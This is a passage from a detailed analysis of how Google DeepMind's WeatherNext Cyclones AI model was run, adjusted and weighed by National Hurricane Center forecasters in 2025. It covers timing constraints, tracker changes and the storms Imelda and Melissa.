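One referee's main objection concerned what happens to the storm grids after each step. The calculation has this form:

weather and storms at time t = network(weather at t − 6 h, weather at t − 12 h, random numbers)

The program saves the storm grids for the tracker but leaves them out of the next step's input. For example, if the storm grids show a hurricane with 140 kt winds while the weather map for the same hour shows a blurred storm with 80 kt winds, the next step starts from the 80 kt storm. In a regional physics model such as HAFS, by contrast, the strongest winds are part of the simulated atmosphere, so they affect how much heat the storm draws from the sea and how it then develops.

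The referee concluded that the system was best understood as a global weather model with an added module that diagnoses cyclones. The referee therefore thought the draft overstated its case by describing a "paradigm shift" and implying that the model simulated a storm's inner structure. The referee also asked why the team had trained the two parts together instead of building a good weather model first and then a separate network to estimate the storms from its output.

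The researchers agreed that predicted storm properties do not influence the predicted weather. They revised the paper to say that the model "infers" a cyclone's fine-scale features, and removed wording that suggested it simulated them. But they defended training the model on storm and weather data together. They argued that fewer than 5,000 storms are too few to learn from alone, so the storm predictions benefit from what the network learns about the atmosphere from the much larger weather datasets. They argued that training on storms can also improve how the network represents the weather around a cyclone. The referee replied that the concerns had been "mostly addressed".

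The ablations support only part of this defence. The smaller track errors at five to seven days are evidence that training on storms improved the weather forecast, since the tracker in that experiment used only the weather map. The authors told the referee that this was a "meaningful coupling" between the two parts, but in the published supplement they call the improvement marginal. For intensity, neither experiment tested the referee's alternative, a separate network trained to estimate storms from a finished weather forecast, which might have done nearly as well or much worse.

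Because the storm grids are not an input, the model also estimates a storm's strength afresh at each step, without using its own estimate from six hours earlier. In principle, the predicted wind could jump up and down. The developers said they chose this design deliberately, because the storm estimates available in real time have different errors from the best tracks used in training, and feeding them into the network could have made it less reliable. They argued that serious jumps would have caused many false predictions of rapid intensification, which they did not find, and that forecasters had not reported any such jumps. This evidence is indirect, and the developers accepted that minor inconsistencies were possible.

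If an aircraft has just measured winds of 130 kt in a hurricane, the network does not receive that figure. It has only the ECMWF's blurred version of the storm, so its forecast can start from the wrong strength and needs adjusting before the NHC can use it.

### The puzzle of the coarse grid

The model's grid is about 14 times coarser in each direction than the finest grid in HAFS. The model can still predict a strong hurricane because the wind it predicts on the storm grids does not have to appear anywhere on the weather map. The older Decay-SHIPS model also estimates intensity from a storm's surroundings. It remains unexplained why a 28 km map contains enough information for such accurate intensity forecasts.

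A smaller version of the model has grid points 111 km apart, so the whole core of a hurricane can fit between them. It was less accurate than the full model, but it mostly predicted the track, intensity and size of storms from 2023 and 2024 better than the older models it was compared with. Its forecasts for the first days were too spread out, and its probabilities of rapid intensification were less reliable. A finer grid may therefore help, but comparing the two versions doesn't show how much, because the smaller one also has fewer layers and only one trained copy.

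Google DeepMind released the code and trained parameters in August 2026 and said it hoped to find the explanation together with outside researchers.

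## How a model run reached forecasters before the deadline

WeatherNext Cyclones can compute a 15-day forecast in about a minute, but the newest run available to NHC forecasters had started at least six hours earlier. The delay came from the ECMWF analysis that the model starts from. At the 1200 UTC cycle, for example, forecasters used the 0600 run, which the NHC had adjusted to match the storm's position and strength at 1200.

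### Waiting for the starting data

An ECMWF analysis uses observations from up to three hours after the time it describes, so the analysis for 1200 cannot be complete before 1500, when the NHC's official forecast is due. Customers receive it at 1740, according to the delivery schedule ECMWF published in May 2026, so a faster AI model that started from this analysis would still have missed the deadline.

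The NHC calls a model "late" if its run finishes after the official forecast for the same cycle. The GFS is a late model because its 1200 run finishes at about 1600. WeatherNext Cyclones runs much faster than the GFS, but its 1200 run could not begin until more than an hour and a half after the GFS run had finished.

The timetable for the 1200 cycle looked roughly like this:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
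|---|---|
| 0600 | The time that the newest usable analysis describes |
| 0900 | Cut-off for observations in that analysis |
| 1140 | ECMWF delivers the analysis |
| 1200 | The NHC's forecast cycle begins |
| 1230 | Deadline for the WeatherNext Cyclones run |
| 1245 | The forecaster sends the storm's current position and strength to the supercomputer |
| 1300 | Guidance arrives |
| 1500 | The NHC releases the official forecast |
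| 1740 | ECMWF delivers the analysis for 1200 |

On ECMWF's standard schedule, Google had 50 minutes to receive the analysis, run the model, extract the storm tracks and send them to the NHC. The ECMWF times may have been slightly different in 2025, and it is unclear whether Google used the earlier delivery that ECMWF also offers. Running the model took up little of the 50 minutes. Alet and colleagues ran 64 forecasts at once on 64 chips, and also produced a larger ensemble of 1,000 forecasts in real time.

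A late analysis could easily have made the cyclone forecast miss the 1300 guidance, which was due 30 minutes after the forecast's 1230 deadline. Google aims to publish the 0600 run of a related model, WeatherNext 2, at 1250, usually give or take 15 minutes, but warns that late input data can occasionally delay it by an hour or more.

ECMWF's physics ensemble takes more than six and a half hours to arrive, so forecasters typically use a run that is 12 hours old. WeatherNext Cyclones therefore often had more recent starting data, even though both systems depend on ECMWF analyses. The NHC grades adjusted forecasts the same way whether they are six or 12 hours old, so some of the model's advantage over ECMWF forecasts in live use could come from this difference in age.

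### Adjusting the run to the current storm

The NHC calls this adjustment "interpolation". When it developed the method, late models gave a storm's position only every 12 hours, so a program had to interpolate between those positions before it could shift a forecast by six hours. Alet and colleagues call it "earlification" because it turns a late forecast into an early one.

Suppose the 0600 run predicts that at 1200 a hurricane will be at 20.0°N, 65.0°W with winds of 75 kt. The forecaster then finds it at 20.3°N, 65.4°W with winds of 85 kt. The model has put the storm about 29 n mi too far southeast and made it 10 kt too weak. The program moves every later position 0.3° north and 0.4° west, and adds 10 kt to every wind speed. It also subtracts six hours from every lead time. All the numbers in this example are invented:

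| Hours into the 0600 run | Original forecast | Lead time in the 1200 cycle | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20.0°N, 65.0°W, 75 kt | 0 h | 20.3°N, 65.4°W, 85 kt |
| 18 | 20.8°N, 67.2°W, 82 kt | 12 h | 21.1°N, 67.6°W, 92 kt |
| 30 | 21.7°N, 69.3°W, 90 kt | 24 h | 22.0°N, 69.7°W, 100 kt |
| 54 | 24.0°N, 72.6°W, 100 kt | 48 h | 24.3°N, 73.0°W, 110 kt |
| 126 | 33.5°N, 70.0°W, 80 kt | 120 h | 33.8°N, 70.4°W, 90 kt |

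In the adjusted forecast, the storm follows a path of the same shape and still strengthens by 15 kt in the first day. A five-day forecast in the NHC's files extends five and a quarter days from the start of the model run.

Before shifting a forecast, the NHC smooths it to remove brief jumps. NOAA's code for another tool in the NHC's guidance system shows one way of doing this. It gives each wind speed a weight of one half and the values just before and after it a quarter each. If three successive winds were 70, 90 and 80 kt, the middle value would become 82.5 kt.

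That code also reduces the wind correction as the forecast goes on. This makes sense if an error in a storm's current strength matters less for its strength days later. In the example, if the 10 kt correction shrank steadily to zero over 48 hours, the 24-hour forecast would be 95 kt instead of 100 kt, and the 48-hour forecast would stay at the original 100 kt. Cangialosi and colleagues describe only a simple shift, so it is unclear whether the correction to WeatherNext Cyclones also shrank over time.

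The adjustment corrects the storm's starting point but does not update the weather around it. If an aircraft measures a change in a hurricane's steering winds at 1100, the measurement is too late for the 0600 analysis, so the adjusted track still follows the winds that the model predicted from the older data. A storm that has drifted north may also have entered different winds, but the program only moves the old path north.

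When the 0600 run was missing, the rules allowed the NHC to use the 0000 run instead, adjusted so that its 12-hour forecast matched the observed storm. The NHC does not adjust runs more than 12 hours old, so two missing runs in a row could leave forecasters without an adjusted forecast from the model.

### Where observations of the storm entered

The adjustment needs the storm's position and strength at 1200, but the tracker needs its position at 0600, when the model run starts. In live use, the tracker took this position from TCVitals ("tropical cyclone vital statistics"), a text database with one line for each storm at each recorded time, normally every six hours. The NHC supplies the records for its own regions, and the US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center those for most of the rest of the world.

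NOAA's *Format of Tropical Cyclone Vital Statistics Records (“TCVITALS”)* (2015) includes a sample record for Hurricane Raymond at 0600 UTC on 21 October 2013. It lists the storm's centre at 16.0°N, 102.2°W, moving north-northwest at 2.1 metres per second (about 4 kt), with a central pressure of 967 millibars and a maximum wind of 49 metres per second (about 95 kt). Winds of 34 kt extended 111 km to the northeast but only 74 km to the southwest. The next record, six hours later, lists a maximum wind of 54 metres per second (about 105 kt).

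Only the tracker used these figures; the neural network did not receive them. In tests on past storms, Alet and colleagues instead started the tracker from the best tracks in IBTrACS. Best tracks do not exist in real time, so the live forecasts began from rougher estimates.

### From 50 forecasts to one line

Forecasters often compare models as single lines on a map, so the NHC needed to reduce the 50 forecasts to one track and one series of wind speeds. Its files list the ensemble mean under two codes, GDMN and GDMI. GDMI, the version adjusted to the current storm, covers track, intensity and storm size, given as wind radii.

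For their own evaluations, Alet and colleagues placed the mean track at the centre of the 50 predicted positions and took an ordinary average of the wind speeds. They left out any forecast in which the storm no longer existed, and calculated a mean only if at least 30% of the forecasts (15 of the 50) still had a storm. If 30 forecasts have a storm after five days, with average winds of 60 kt, and the other 20 have none, the mean is 60 kt and does not reflect the 40% chance that the storm will have died out.

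The mean can also describe something that none of the forecasts predicts. If half of them put a hurricane at 70°W and half at 80°W, the mean puts it at 75°W, even though the model may give a storm there a low probability. Averaging still tends to reduce errors, as it does in a consensus of models. Alet and colleagues acknowledged that this gives an ensemble mean a systematic advantage over a single run of a physics model. They defended the comparison on the grounds that forecasters use ensemble means and the NHC grades them alongside single runs.

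Forecasters could see the full range of outcomes on two other displays, Weather Lab and the NHC's experimental cloud-based AWIPS display. Weather Lab users can view each of the 50 tracks, open charts for individual storms and, according to Google's guide to the site, download the forecasts in the file format of the NHC's own forecasting system. A National Weather Service image from the AWIPS display shows Tropical Storm Gabrielle with the Google tracks in orange and those of AI-GEFS, an AI ensemble from NOAA, in yellow.

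As kashif notes, FNV3 was the public name for the 2025 model, while GDMI was the version that the NHC had processed. The two could show the storm in different places for the same hour, as in the example above, even when the underlying forecasts agreed.

### Missing forecasts

GDMI was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025 or the first five in the eastern North Pacific. The model itself was already running for at least some of them, since WJXT had shown its predictions for Andrea, the first Atlantic storm. Cangialosi and colleagues reported the gap but did not explain it.

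One of the missing Pacific storms was Erick, which strengthened rapidly before striking southern Mexico in June. The NHC's own forecasts greatly underestimated how much it would strengthen. Erick would have been a useful live test because Google had used a similar storm, Otis, to demonstrate the model in Miami. Without Erick, the NHC's Pacific comparison lacks one of the season's most difficult intensity forecasts.

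The gaps reduced the sample much more in the Pacific than in the Atlantic. The NHC graded 262 official Pacific forecasts at 12 hours, but only 180 entered the comparison with GDMI and other models. In the Atlantic, 193 of 215 entered the track comparison. Some of these losses came from gaps in other models. When the NHC repeated the Pacific comparison without GDMI, the official forecasts performed about as well against the remaining models as before.

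Cangialosi and colleagues also wrote that some AI models were "not consistently available on a timely basis" for routine use, but did not name them. GDMI was available often enough to meet the NHC's two-thirds requirement, and it was the only AI weather model in the season's main comparisons. Forecasters still needed each cycle's run to arrive in time for the advisory they were preparing.

### A new tracker in September

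Google changed the tracker during the season. The original version estimated a storm's wind speed and size by averaging values from several grid points, with more weight on points where the network predicted a higher probability of a storm. Alet and colleagues found that this smoothed the predictions, especially of wind radii.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the network predicts 34 kt winds extending 180 km to the northeast if the storm's centre is at one grid point, but 140 or 120 km if it is at one of two neighbouring points. If the first point has a weight of 1 and the others have weights of 0.5, the average is 155 km, which is 25 km too small for a storm centred on the first point. The tracker had already chosen one centre, but the averaging mixed in sizes that applied to other possible centres.

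The replacement tracker, which Google introduced on 25 September 2025, interpolated the values at the chosen centre instead. It also added a pruning step, because the original tracker could jump away from the storm it was following. The neural network stayed the same, so the underlying predictions did not change, but intensity forecasts improved noticeably and forecasts of wind radii improved greatly.

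Forecasters therefore used two versions of the system under one name. They had the original tracker for Hurricane Erin in August and the new one for Melissa in late October. Experience from the summer was a poor guide to how well the model would predict a storm's size in October. The NHC's scores for GDMI also combine forecasts from both versions, so they do not measure exactly how well the later system would have done over a whole season. The *Nature* study later tested the two trackers separately.

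## How forecasters weighed the model against physics models

NHC forecasters decided case by case how much weight to give WeatherNext Cyclones. In the cases below, they blended its forecast with a consensus or with their own previous forecast, or they noted where it differed and left the official track unchanged.

Forecasters' published discussions are the main evidence of how they weighed the model, but these are short and mention only some of the guidance they looked at. A forecaster may have used the model even if the discussion doesn't mention it. The NHC also issued more than 500 forecasts in 2025, so discussions of a few storms can show forecasters' reasoning but not how often they relied on the model.

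### August and early September

Hurricane Erin was the first big test of DeepMind's model, WeatherNext Cyclones. On 17 August, with Erin's winds at 110 kt, forecaster Pasch shifted the three-to-four-day track forecast slightly west because the model consensus had shifted that way. Pasch also noted that the intensity forecast agreed well with HCCA, a consensus model. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Erin Discussion Number 25* (2025) does not mention WeatherNext Cyclones.

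After the storm, Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reported that DeepMind's model had beaten many of the leading conventional models. *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*, from the weather website The Eyewall, listed DeepMind's model, HAFS-A and HCCA as the best for Erin's track, so a forecaster who stayed close to HCCA probably lost little accuracy.

In early September the model gave an early sign that a storm would not form. The NHC had given a disturbance called 91L a high chance of becoming a tropical cyclone since Tuesday 2 September, and by Friday morning the chance was 90%. But overnight, WeatherNext Cyclones had led several models in a shift away from predicting development. According to Local 10's *Forecast Falter* (2025), the remaining models followed by late Friday. On Saturday the NHC quickly cut its odds and removed 91L from its map.

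The NHC thus changed its forecast about a day after the model's changed. The delay was reasonable, since the model had only about three months of public forecasts and had produced a false alarm of its own. The Eyewall pointed out that on 4 August the model predicted the future Erin a week ahead, but also a second storm in front of it that never developed.

Hurricane Kiko was crossing the Pacific towards Hawaii at about the same time. As it neared the central Pacific, a National Hurricane Center forecaster set the forecast track between the previous one and the consensus aids, again without crediting WeatherNext Cyclones.

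The GFS performed very poorly in the Atlantic in 2025. Local 10 reported that forecasters noticed this early, gave the GFS less weight, and paid more attention to WeatherNext Cyclones and to the ECMWF's ensembles and AI models. The official forecast usually has a bad year when the GFS does, but in 2025 it didn't. Local 10 thought WeatherNext Cyclones was the likely reason, which is plausible, though the ECMWF's forecasts could also have offset some of the GFS's errors.

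### Gabrielle and Humberto

By 22 September, Pasch was mentioning the model. Hurricane Gabrielle was east of Bermuda with winds of 120 kt and about to cross the Atlantic towards the Azores. In *Hurricane Gabrielle Discussion Number 25* (2025), Pasch wrote that the Google DeepMind forecast lay a little north of the model consensus. He kept the official track close to the previous one without explaining why he disregarded the difference.

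The official three-day forecast put Gabrielle's centre at 38.8°N. The best track in *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Gabrielle* (Blake, 2025) has it at 37.6°N, about 70 n mi farther south. Shifting the official forecast towards the more northerly AI forecast would probably have increased the error.

Forecasters gave the model more weight a few days later, on Hurricane Humberto. Early on 27 September, forecaster Bucci moved Humberto's track slightly east, between the Google ensemble mean and the previous official forecast (*Hurricane Humberto Discussion Number 11*, 2025). Six hours later, D. Zelinsky described the new track as closest to a blend of the Google ensemble mean, the mean of NOAA's AI-GEFS ensemble, and the previous official forecast (*Hurricane Humberto Discussion Number 12*, 2025). Both models in that blend were AI models, but physics models still had some influence because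 they had helped shape the earlier official forecasts.

The Eyewall later judged that WeatherNext Cyclones and the GFS had both predicted Humberto's track well. Forecasters had good reason to distrust the GFS by then, but a model that does poorly on average over a season can still predict the next storm well.

### Imelda's turn out to sea

Forecasters explained how they weighed the models in the most detail in their discussions of Imelda. On 27 September it was still Tropical Depression Nine, near eastern Cuba and the Bahamas, and they expected it to move north towards the southeastern United States. A trough (an elongated area of low pressure) over the southeastern states and a ridge of high pressure over the Atlantic were steering it. The trough could draw the depression close to the Carolinas if it moved quickly. If it moved slowly, Humberto, to its east, would weaken the ridge first,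 and the depression would turn sharply east and out to sea.

At 11 am that day, Reinhart wrote in *Tropical Depression Nine Discussion Number 4* (2025) that the forecasts diverged beyond 72 hours. Members disagreed within each of the GFS, ECMWF and Google ensembles, so choosing one system would not have settled it. Reinhart had low confidence in the later part of the track and kept a much slower eastward turn than most models predicted. At 5 pm, in *Tropical Depression Nine Discussion Number 5* (2025), Reinhart stayed with a consensus approach. The latest ECMWF run showed the storm lingering offshore, while many other global models showed it moving quickly east.

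By 11 pm the depression had been moving more slowly than expected for 12 to 24 hours, which made the sharp eastward turn more likely. In *Tropical Depression Nine Discussion Number 6* (2025), the forecaster on duty, Papin, moved the track that way, placing it roughly midway between the GFS and the ECMWF and close to HCCA, but not as far south and east as GDMI.

The next forecaster, Blake, moved the forecast again at 5 am on 28 September, though much less than the latest consensus models had moved. In *Tropical Depression Nine Discussion Number 7* (2025), Blake attributed the smaller shift to "continuity constraints". Forecasters avoid large jumps between advisories because the next model runs may jump back, and people deciding whether to prepare would see the forecast swing back and forth.

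Papin was on duty for several of the later forecasts and leaned further towards the AI model:

- At 11 am on 28 September, Papin stayed very close to HCCA but used a little more of GDMI by the fifth day, according to *Tropical Depression Nine Discussion Number 8* (2025).
- At 5 pm, with the depression now Tropical Storm Imelda, the track was closer to GDMI than to any other forecast but not quite as fast, as *Tropical Storm Imelda Discussion Number 9* (2025) notes.
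- At 11 am on 29 September, the ECMWF was among the slowest models, and the GFS and GDMI were among the fastest. In *Tropical Storm Imelda Discussion Number 12* (2025), Papin blended HCCA with GDMI, and did so again six hours later in *Tropical Storm Imelda Discussion Number 13* (2025).

Imelda did turn sharply east. It passed extremely close to Bermuda on the night of 1 October, according to the Weather Prediction Center's *Hurricane Imelda*. The National Hurricane Center's *Post-Tropical Cyclone Imelda Advisory Number 24* (2025) put the centre at 33.2°N, 59.5°W at 1500 UTC on 2 October, moving east-northeast at about 25 kt. Three hours earlier it would have been near 32.9°N, 60.9°W. The 11 am forecasts on three successive days all included a position for that earlier hour, 1200 UTC, so they can be compared directly:

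| Forecast issued at 11 am on | Lead time | Predicted centre | Approximate miss | Average official error, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September | 120 h | 31.5°N, 75.0°W | 720 n mi | 185 n mi |
| 28 September | 96 h | 31.0°N, 68.0°W | 380 n mi | 129 n mi |
| 29 September | 72 h | 33.7°N, 60.0°W | 65 n mi | 90 n mi |

The first forecast missed by almost four times the usual distance, and the third was better than average. In between, the predicted position for that hour moved east with every forecast from 11 am on 27 September to 5 pm on 28 September, from 75°W to about 65°W. Part of this shift came from changes in the models' forecasts. But if each forecast had made full use of the evidence, some of the later corrections should have gone west. Five consecutive corrections in one direction suggest that the corrections were too small, and Blake's wording confirms that at least one was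 deliberately small.

WeatherNext Cyclones seems to have been ahead of the official forecast in predicting Imelda's turn. In *Imelda's landfall unlikely in Southeast but rainfall impacts expected*, Norcross credited it with leading the way. Norcross had advised Google's team, but Papin's note that GDMI lay south and east of the official track on 27 September supports the claim.

The caution was still defensible. Part of Florida's east coast was under a tropical storm watch on 27 September, and some ensemble members still brought the storm ashore. Moving the track out to sea too early could have led people to stop preparing, a worse error than keeping it near the coast for another day. GDMI was also probably less accurate than the official forecast on 29 September. The official forecast put the storm slightly too far along its path, and the GDMI track was faster.

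In all of these discussions, forecasters cited the model only for track. For intensity, they cited HCCA, other consensus aids, the regional hurricane models or SHIPS. A month later, they also cited DeepMind's model in support of an intensity forecast for Melissa.

### Why forecasters kept both kinds of model

Hogsett told the National Weather Service that AI models give forecasters new, independent guidance on the range of possible outcomes. Hogsett also said that physics models had done better on some storms in 2025. Blake's report on Gabrielle and Beven's *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Kiko* (2025) support this. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles, and its figures for Kiko cover the period when the hurricane was east of 140°W.

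| Forecast | Gabrielle, 24 h | Gabrielle, 72 h | Kiko, 24 h | Kiko, 72 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 26.2 | 74.5 | 18.4 | 61.0 |
| GDMI | 25.6 | 91.9 | 18.7 | 46.2 |
| GFS | 30.8 | 89.7 | 20.8 | 63.1 |
| ECMWF | 29.6 | 77.5 | 23.1 | 85.5 |
| HAFS-A | 38.6 | 137.4 | 21.1 | 75.7 |
| HCCA | 27.7 | 93.8 | 17.5 | 61.1 |
| Average of GFS and ECMWF | 26.8 | 69.2 | 17.3 | 53.4 |

At three days, the ECMWF was more accurate than GDMI for Gabrielle but less accurate for Kiko. GDMI's advantage for Kiko grew at longer lead times, and at five days its average error was 82 n mi, against 133 n mi for the official forecast. The official forecast for Gabrielle beat every model in the table at three days, which suggests that the forecasters' judgement improved it.

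In the last row, the average of two physics models was more accurate at 72 hours than either model alone for both storms, which complicates the argument for mixing AI with physics. The two models' errors already differed enough to cancel in part. WeatherNext Cyclones adds another source of differing errors, but it is not wholly independent of the ECMWF model, since both start from ECMWF analyses and share any mistakes in them.

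The differences were sharper in the intensity forecasts for Kiko. While the hurricane was east of 140°W, GDMI's 48-hour forecasts had an average error of 21.6 kt, compared with 15.9 kt for HAFS-A. West of that line, GDMI's average error was 7.8 kt and HAFS-A's was 16.1 kt. Forecasters had no obvious way to know beforehand that GDMI would become the more accurate model.

Averaging the two forecasts would have limited the error, because the mean error of the average cannot exceed the midpoint of the two separate mean errors, which here is 18.8 kt in the east and 12.0 kt in the west. It falls below that midpoint if, in some cases, one forecast is too strong and the other too weak. These figures come from 22 overlapping forecasts in the east and only eight in the west. They also predate the September change of tracker, so they may understate how well the later version would have done.

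### The black-box concern

A forecaster can often see why a physics model predicts what it does. If the GFS turns a storm north because of a trough, the forecaster can compare that trough with the one on satellite images and discount the forecast if the model's trough is too strong. Franklin told Michigan Public that the reasons for an AI model's forecast are harder to see: "you don't really know how it came up with that."

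Franklin put the practical difficulty more strongly in an interview with Freedman, in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*. Franklin, who had just ranked the Google model first for both track and intensity, said it was in some ways "a more difficult tool to use" than the ECMWF or the GFS, because nothing ties it to physics and it can produce almost any answer that it finds in past data. Franklin worried about how a forecaster could tell when the model was wrong.

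Imelda suggests a partial way around this problem for track forecasts. Papin did not need to know how WeatherNext Cyclones had arrived at its forecast, because its track matched one of two physical explanations that the physics models had also produced. Forecasters could then use the storm's slow movement as evidence for or against that explanation. WeatherNext Cyclones also predicts maps of the surrounding weather, so a forecaster with access to them could check its predicted steering winds much as they would with the GFS.

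Intensity is harder to check this way because the model does not simulate the winds around the eye. If it predicts that a hurricane's winds will strengthen by 50 kt in a day, forecasters can check whether the sea is warm and the winds aloft are favourable, but they cannot inspect a simulated eyewall to see whether the strengthening looks realistic, as they could with HAFS.

Forecasters are used to judging confidence in a physics ensemble by how closely its members agree, and they can get some indication of confidence from the 50 WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts in the same way. However, those forecasts share a design, training data and a starting analysis, so they may agree and all be wrong.

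The AI model also differs less from older guidance than the term "black box" implies. HCCA and Decay-SHIPS rely on statistics from past seasons too, and forecasters trust both largely because of their records. Hogsett applied the same test to the AI model, telling Freedman that performance over a whole season matters more than success on one storm. But the older tools have records spanning many seasons, and forecasters can at least examine HCCA's member models individually. A good record is also less reassuring when a storm is unlike those in the record, which is when an explanation would help most.

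Hogsett said that researchers are working on methods to show forecasters why an AI model produced its answer, and that a fuller method is likely to take a few years. Cangialosi told Freedman that AI "makes mistakes", like every other approach, and that no model will get a storm's track, intensity, structure and impacts exactly right.

### Combining models by formula

Much of the weighing happens before a forecaster looks at any single model, because the consensus aids combine models by formula. How much a new model can add depends on how far its errors resemble those already in the mix. Take two forecasts with no consistent bias and the same typical (root-mean-square) error, s. The typical error of their average is:

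s × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. If a consensus and a new model both have a typical error of 60 n mi and ρ is 0.9, averaging them reduces the error only to about 58 n mi. If ρ is 0.5, the error falls to about 52 n mi. A new model can therefore improve the forecast without being more accurate than the consensus, if it tends to be wrong on different occasions.

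A new model still has to be reasonably accurate to improve the consensus. If its typical error were twice that of the consensus, and the correlation between their errors (ρ) were 0.5, the best weight for it would be zero, and an equal average of the two would be worse than the consensus alone. This helps explain why DeMaria and colleagues found in 2024 that adding four earlier AI models improved a track consensus but not an intensity consensus.

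WeatherNext Cyclones was a stronger candidate for both because it forecast intensity better. Alet and colleagues reported in the draft of their *Nature* paper that the model could benefit an operational consensus, and one referee listed this among the results that might make the work a meaningful advance.

During the 2025 season, however, the NHC's main consensus aids do not appear to have included GDMI. CIRA (2026) described work still under way with the NHC in April 2026 to rebuild the simple consensus aids and HCCA to include the model. This is consistent with Papin's discussions, in which he treated HCCA and GDMI as separate forecasts to blend. On 27 September, GDMI lay farther south and east than a track close to HCCA.

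Any weight GDMI had in an official forecast in 2025 came mainly from the forecaster's own judgement, and it could be large. GDMI would count for one-seventh of an equal average of seven models, but for half of an even blend with HCCA, although Papin did not state the proportions. Putting the model into the formulas would make its weight more consistent from one forecaster to the next, but a forecaster who kept blending HCCA with GDMI would then be counting the same model twice.

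## Hurricane Melissa, forecast by forecast

At 1 pm Miami time on 28 October 2025, the NHC reported in *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) that Melissa had come ashore near New Hope, in southwestern Jamaica, with winds of about 160 kt. Those winds tied the record for the strongest Atlantic landfall. Three days earlier, Melissa had been a tropical storm. It became the best-known case of forecasters using WeatherNext Cyclones, but accounts differ on how early the model predicted the storm's strength and how much it influenced the official forecast. The forecasters' discussions, written before anyone knew the outcome, settle most of these points.

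A hurricane reaches Category 3 at 96 kt, Category 4 at 113 kt and Category 5 at 137 kt. Forecasters give winds in steps of 5 kt, so the strongest Category 4 forecast is 135 kt and the weakest Category 5 forecast is 140 kt. The table counts Google forecasts that reached a category at any time, even if the storm was no longer that strong at landfall.

| Issued (Miami time) | Wind at the time | Google's 50 forecasts | Other models | Peak in official forecast |
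|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Oct, 11 am | 45 kt | Most keep the storm in the Caribbean | GFS and HWRF turn it northeast | 70 kt |
| 23 Oct, 5 pm | 40 kt | All reach Category 3 or higher | Some regional models exceed the official peak | 125 kt |
| 24 Oct, 11 am | 40 kt | All reach Category 4 or higher | Many are weaker than the official forecast | 130 kt |
| 24 Oct, 5 pm | 55 kt | Most reach Category 5 | Short-term intensity forecasts rise sharply | 135 kt |
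| 25 Oct, 11 am | 60 kt | About 40 reach Category 5 | ECMWF and HAFS drift towards Jamaica; GFS is farther east | 135 kt |
| 25 Oct, 5 pm | 80 kt | About 40 reach Category 5 | HAFS-A reaches Category 5; GFS joins the other tracks | 140 kt |
| 26 Oct, 5 pm | 125 kt | 48 reach Category 5 | HAFS-B shows a Category 5 landfall | 140 kt |
| 27 Oct, 5 am | 140 kt | Later track moves west | ECMWF's later track also moves west | 145 kt |

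### The first disagreement

Melissa formed south of Hispaniola, the island shared by Haiti and the Dominican Republic. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025), forecasters Cangialosi and Bucci wrote that the GFS and HWRF turned the storm northeast, through a gap in the high pressure to its north, while other models had it stall or drift west. Most members of the GFS, ECMWF and Google ensembles kept Melissa in the Caribbean, and the forecasters set their track between the Google ensemble mean and HCCA.

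Six hours later, in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 2* (2025), Cangialosi explained why the model forecasts differed. If Melissa became well organized, as the GFS predicted, it could turn northeast over Hispaniola. If strong wind shear (a change in wind with height) kept it lopsided, it would probably stall and then drift west. Cangialosi leaned towards the second outcome. That night, in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 3* (2025), Pasch described the GFS as an outlier, while the Google mean was just to the left of the official track.

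The ECMWF's ensembles had a milder version of the same problem. In *Hurricane Melissa*, Magnusson and Prates found that the physics ensemble and the AI ensemble, AIFS, both turned the storm north too early in forecasts from 20 to 22 October, so the predicted storm reached Jamaica's latitude too soon and too far east. Forecasts from both ensembles still had this error around 25 October.

The NHC was not yet forecasting a major hurricane. Cangialosi and Bucci expected Melissa to strengthen slowly to 70 kt by the morning of 26 October, but its winds were about 120 kt by then. Their predicted position for that time was off by only about 100 n mi, compared with a typical five-day error of 185 n mi.

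Michigan Public suggested that the Google model had correctly predicted both Melissa's path and its Category 5 strength a week before landfall. The discussions from that day credit the model with a useful track but don't mention a Category 5 forecast. On 21 October, McNoldy (2025) compared the American, European and Google ensembles on his hurricane blog and noted that many members produced a very strong hurricane while others kept the storm very weak.

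### A major hurricane from a 40-knot storm

By the afternoon of 23 October, almost five days before landfall, Melissa had weakened slightly. Its circulation was broad, tilted, and partly exposed outside the thunderstorms. Papin nevertheless forecast winds of 125 kt within four days. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), he wrote that the intensity models consistently predicted rapid intensification and that all 50 Google forecasts produced a major hurricane (Category 3 or higher). His forecast was closest to GDMI, though some regional hurricane models predicted an even stronger storm.

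The Google model's track forecast was less steady. That morning GDMI had been on the northeastern side of the guidance. By the afternoon it had jumped to the southwestern side, close to the ECMWF, while both versions of HAFS had moved the other way. Papin blended GDMI with HCCA and moved the official track only slightly. His five-day forecast put Melissa at the western end of Jamaica about an hour after its actual landfall there, but the predicted wind was 35 kt too low.

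The next morning, every Google forecast reached at least Category 4. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 13* (2025), Papin again blended HCCA and GDMI for the track, and his four-day position forecast was only 11 n mi off, according to Reinhart. Some of that accuracy was luck. A day later, forecasters had more recent data, but their official position for the same hour was about 67 n mi from Papin's, so it must have missed by at least 55 n mi.

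Melissa's structure improved quickly that afternoon as a new centre formed beneath the thunderstorms. Papin raised the forecast peak to 135 kt in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 14* (2025) and wrote that Category 5 was a distinct possibility. Most of the Google forecasts now reached Category 5.

Two colleagues kept the forecast peak at 135 kt overnight. Beven noted in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 15* (2025) that the latest models had lower peaks, mainly because they took Melissa near or over Jamaica. The official track kept it offshore for at least three days, but a small shift north could bring it to the island much sooner. At 5 am, in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 16* (2025), Berg cited as evidence for a very strong hurricane that 41 of the 50 Google forecasts reached Category 4 or 5 by Monday afternoon. Berg also cited DTOPS, which estimates the chance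 of rapid intensification from physics models and gave a very high probability of a 55 kt rise in 48 hours. Melissa's winds rose by 80 kt in those 48 hours.

### Papin holds at Category 4

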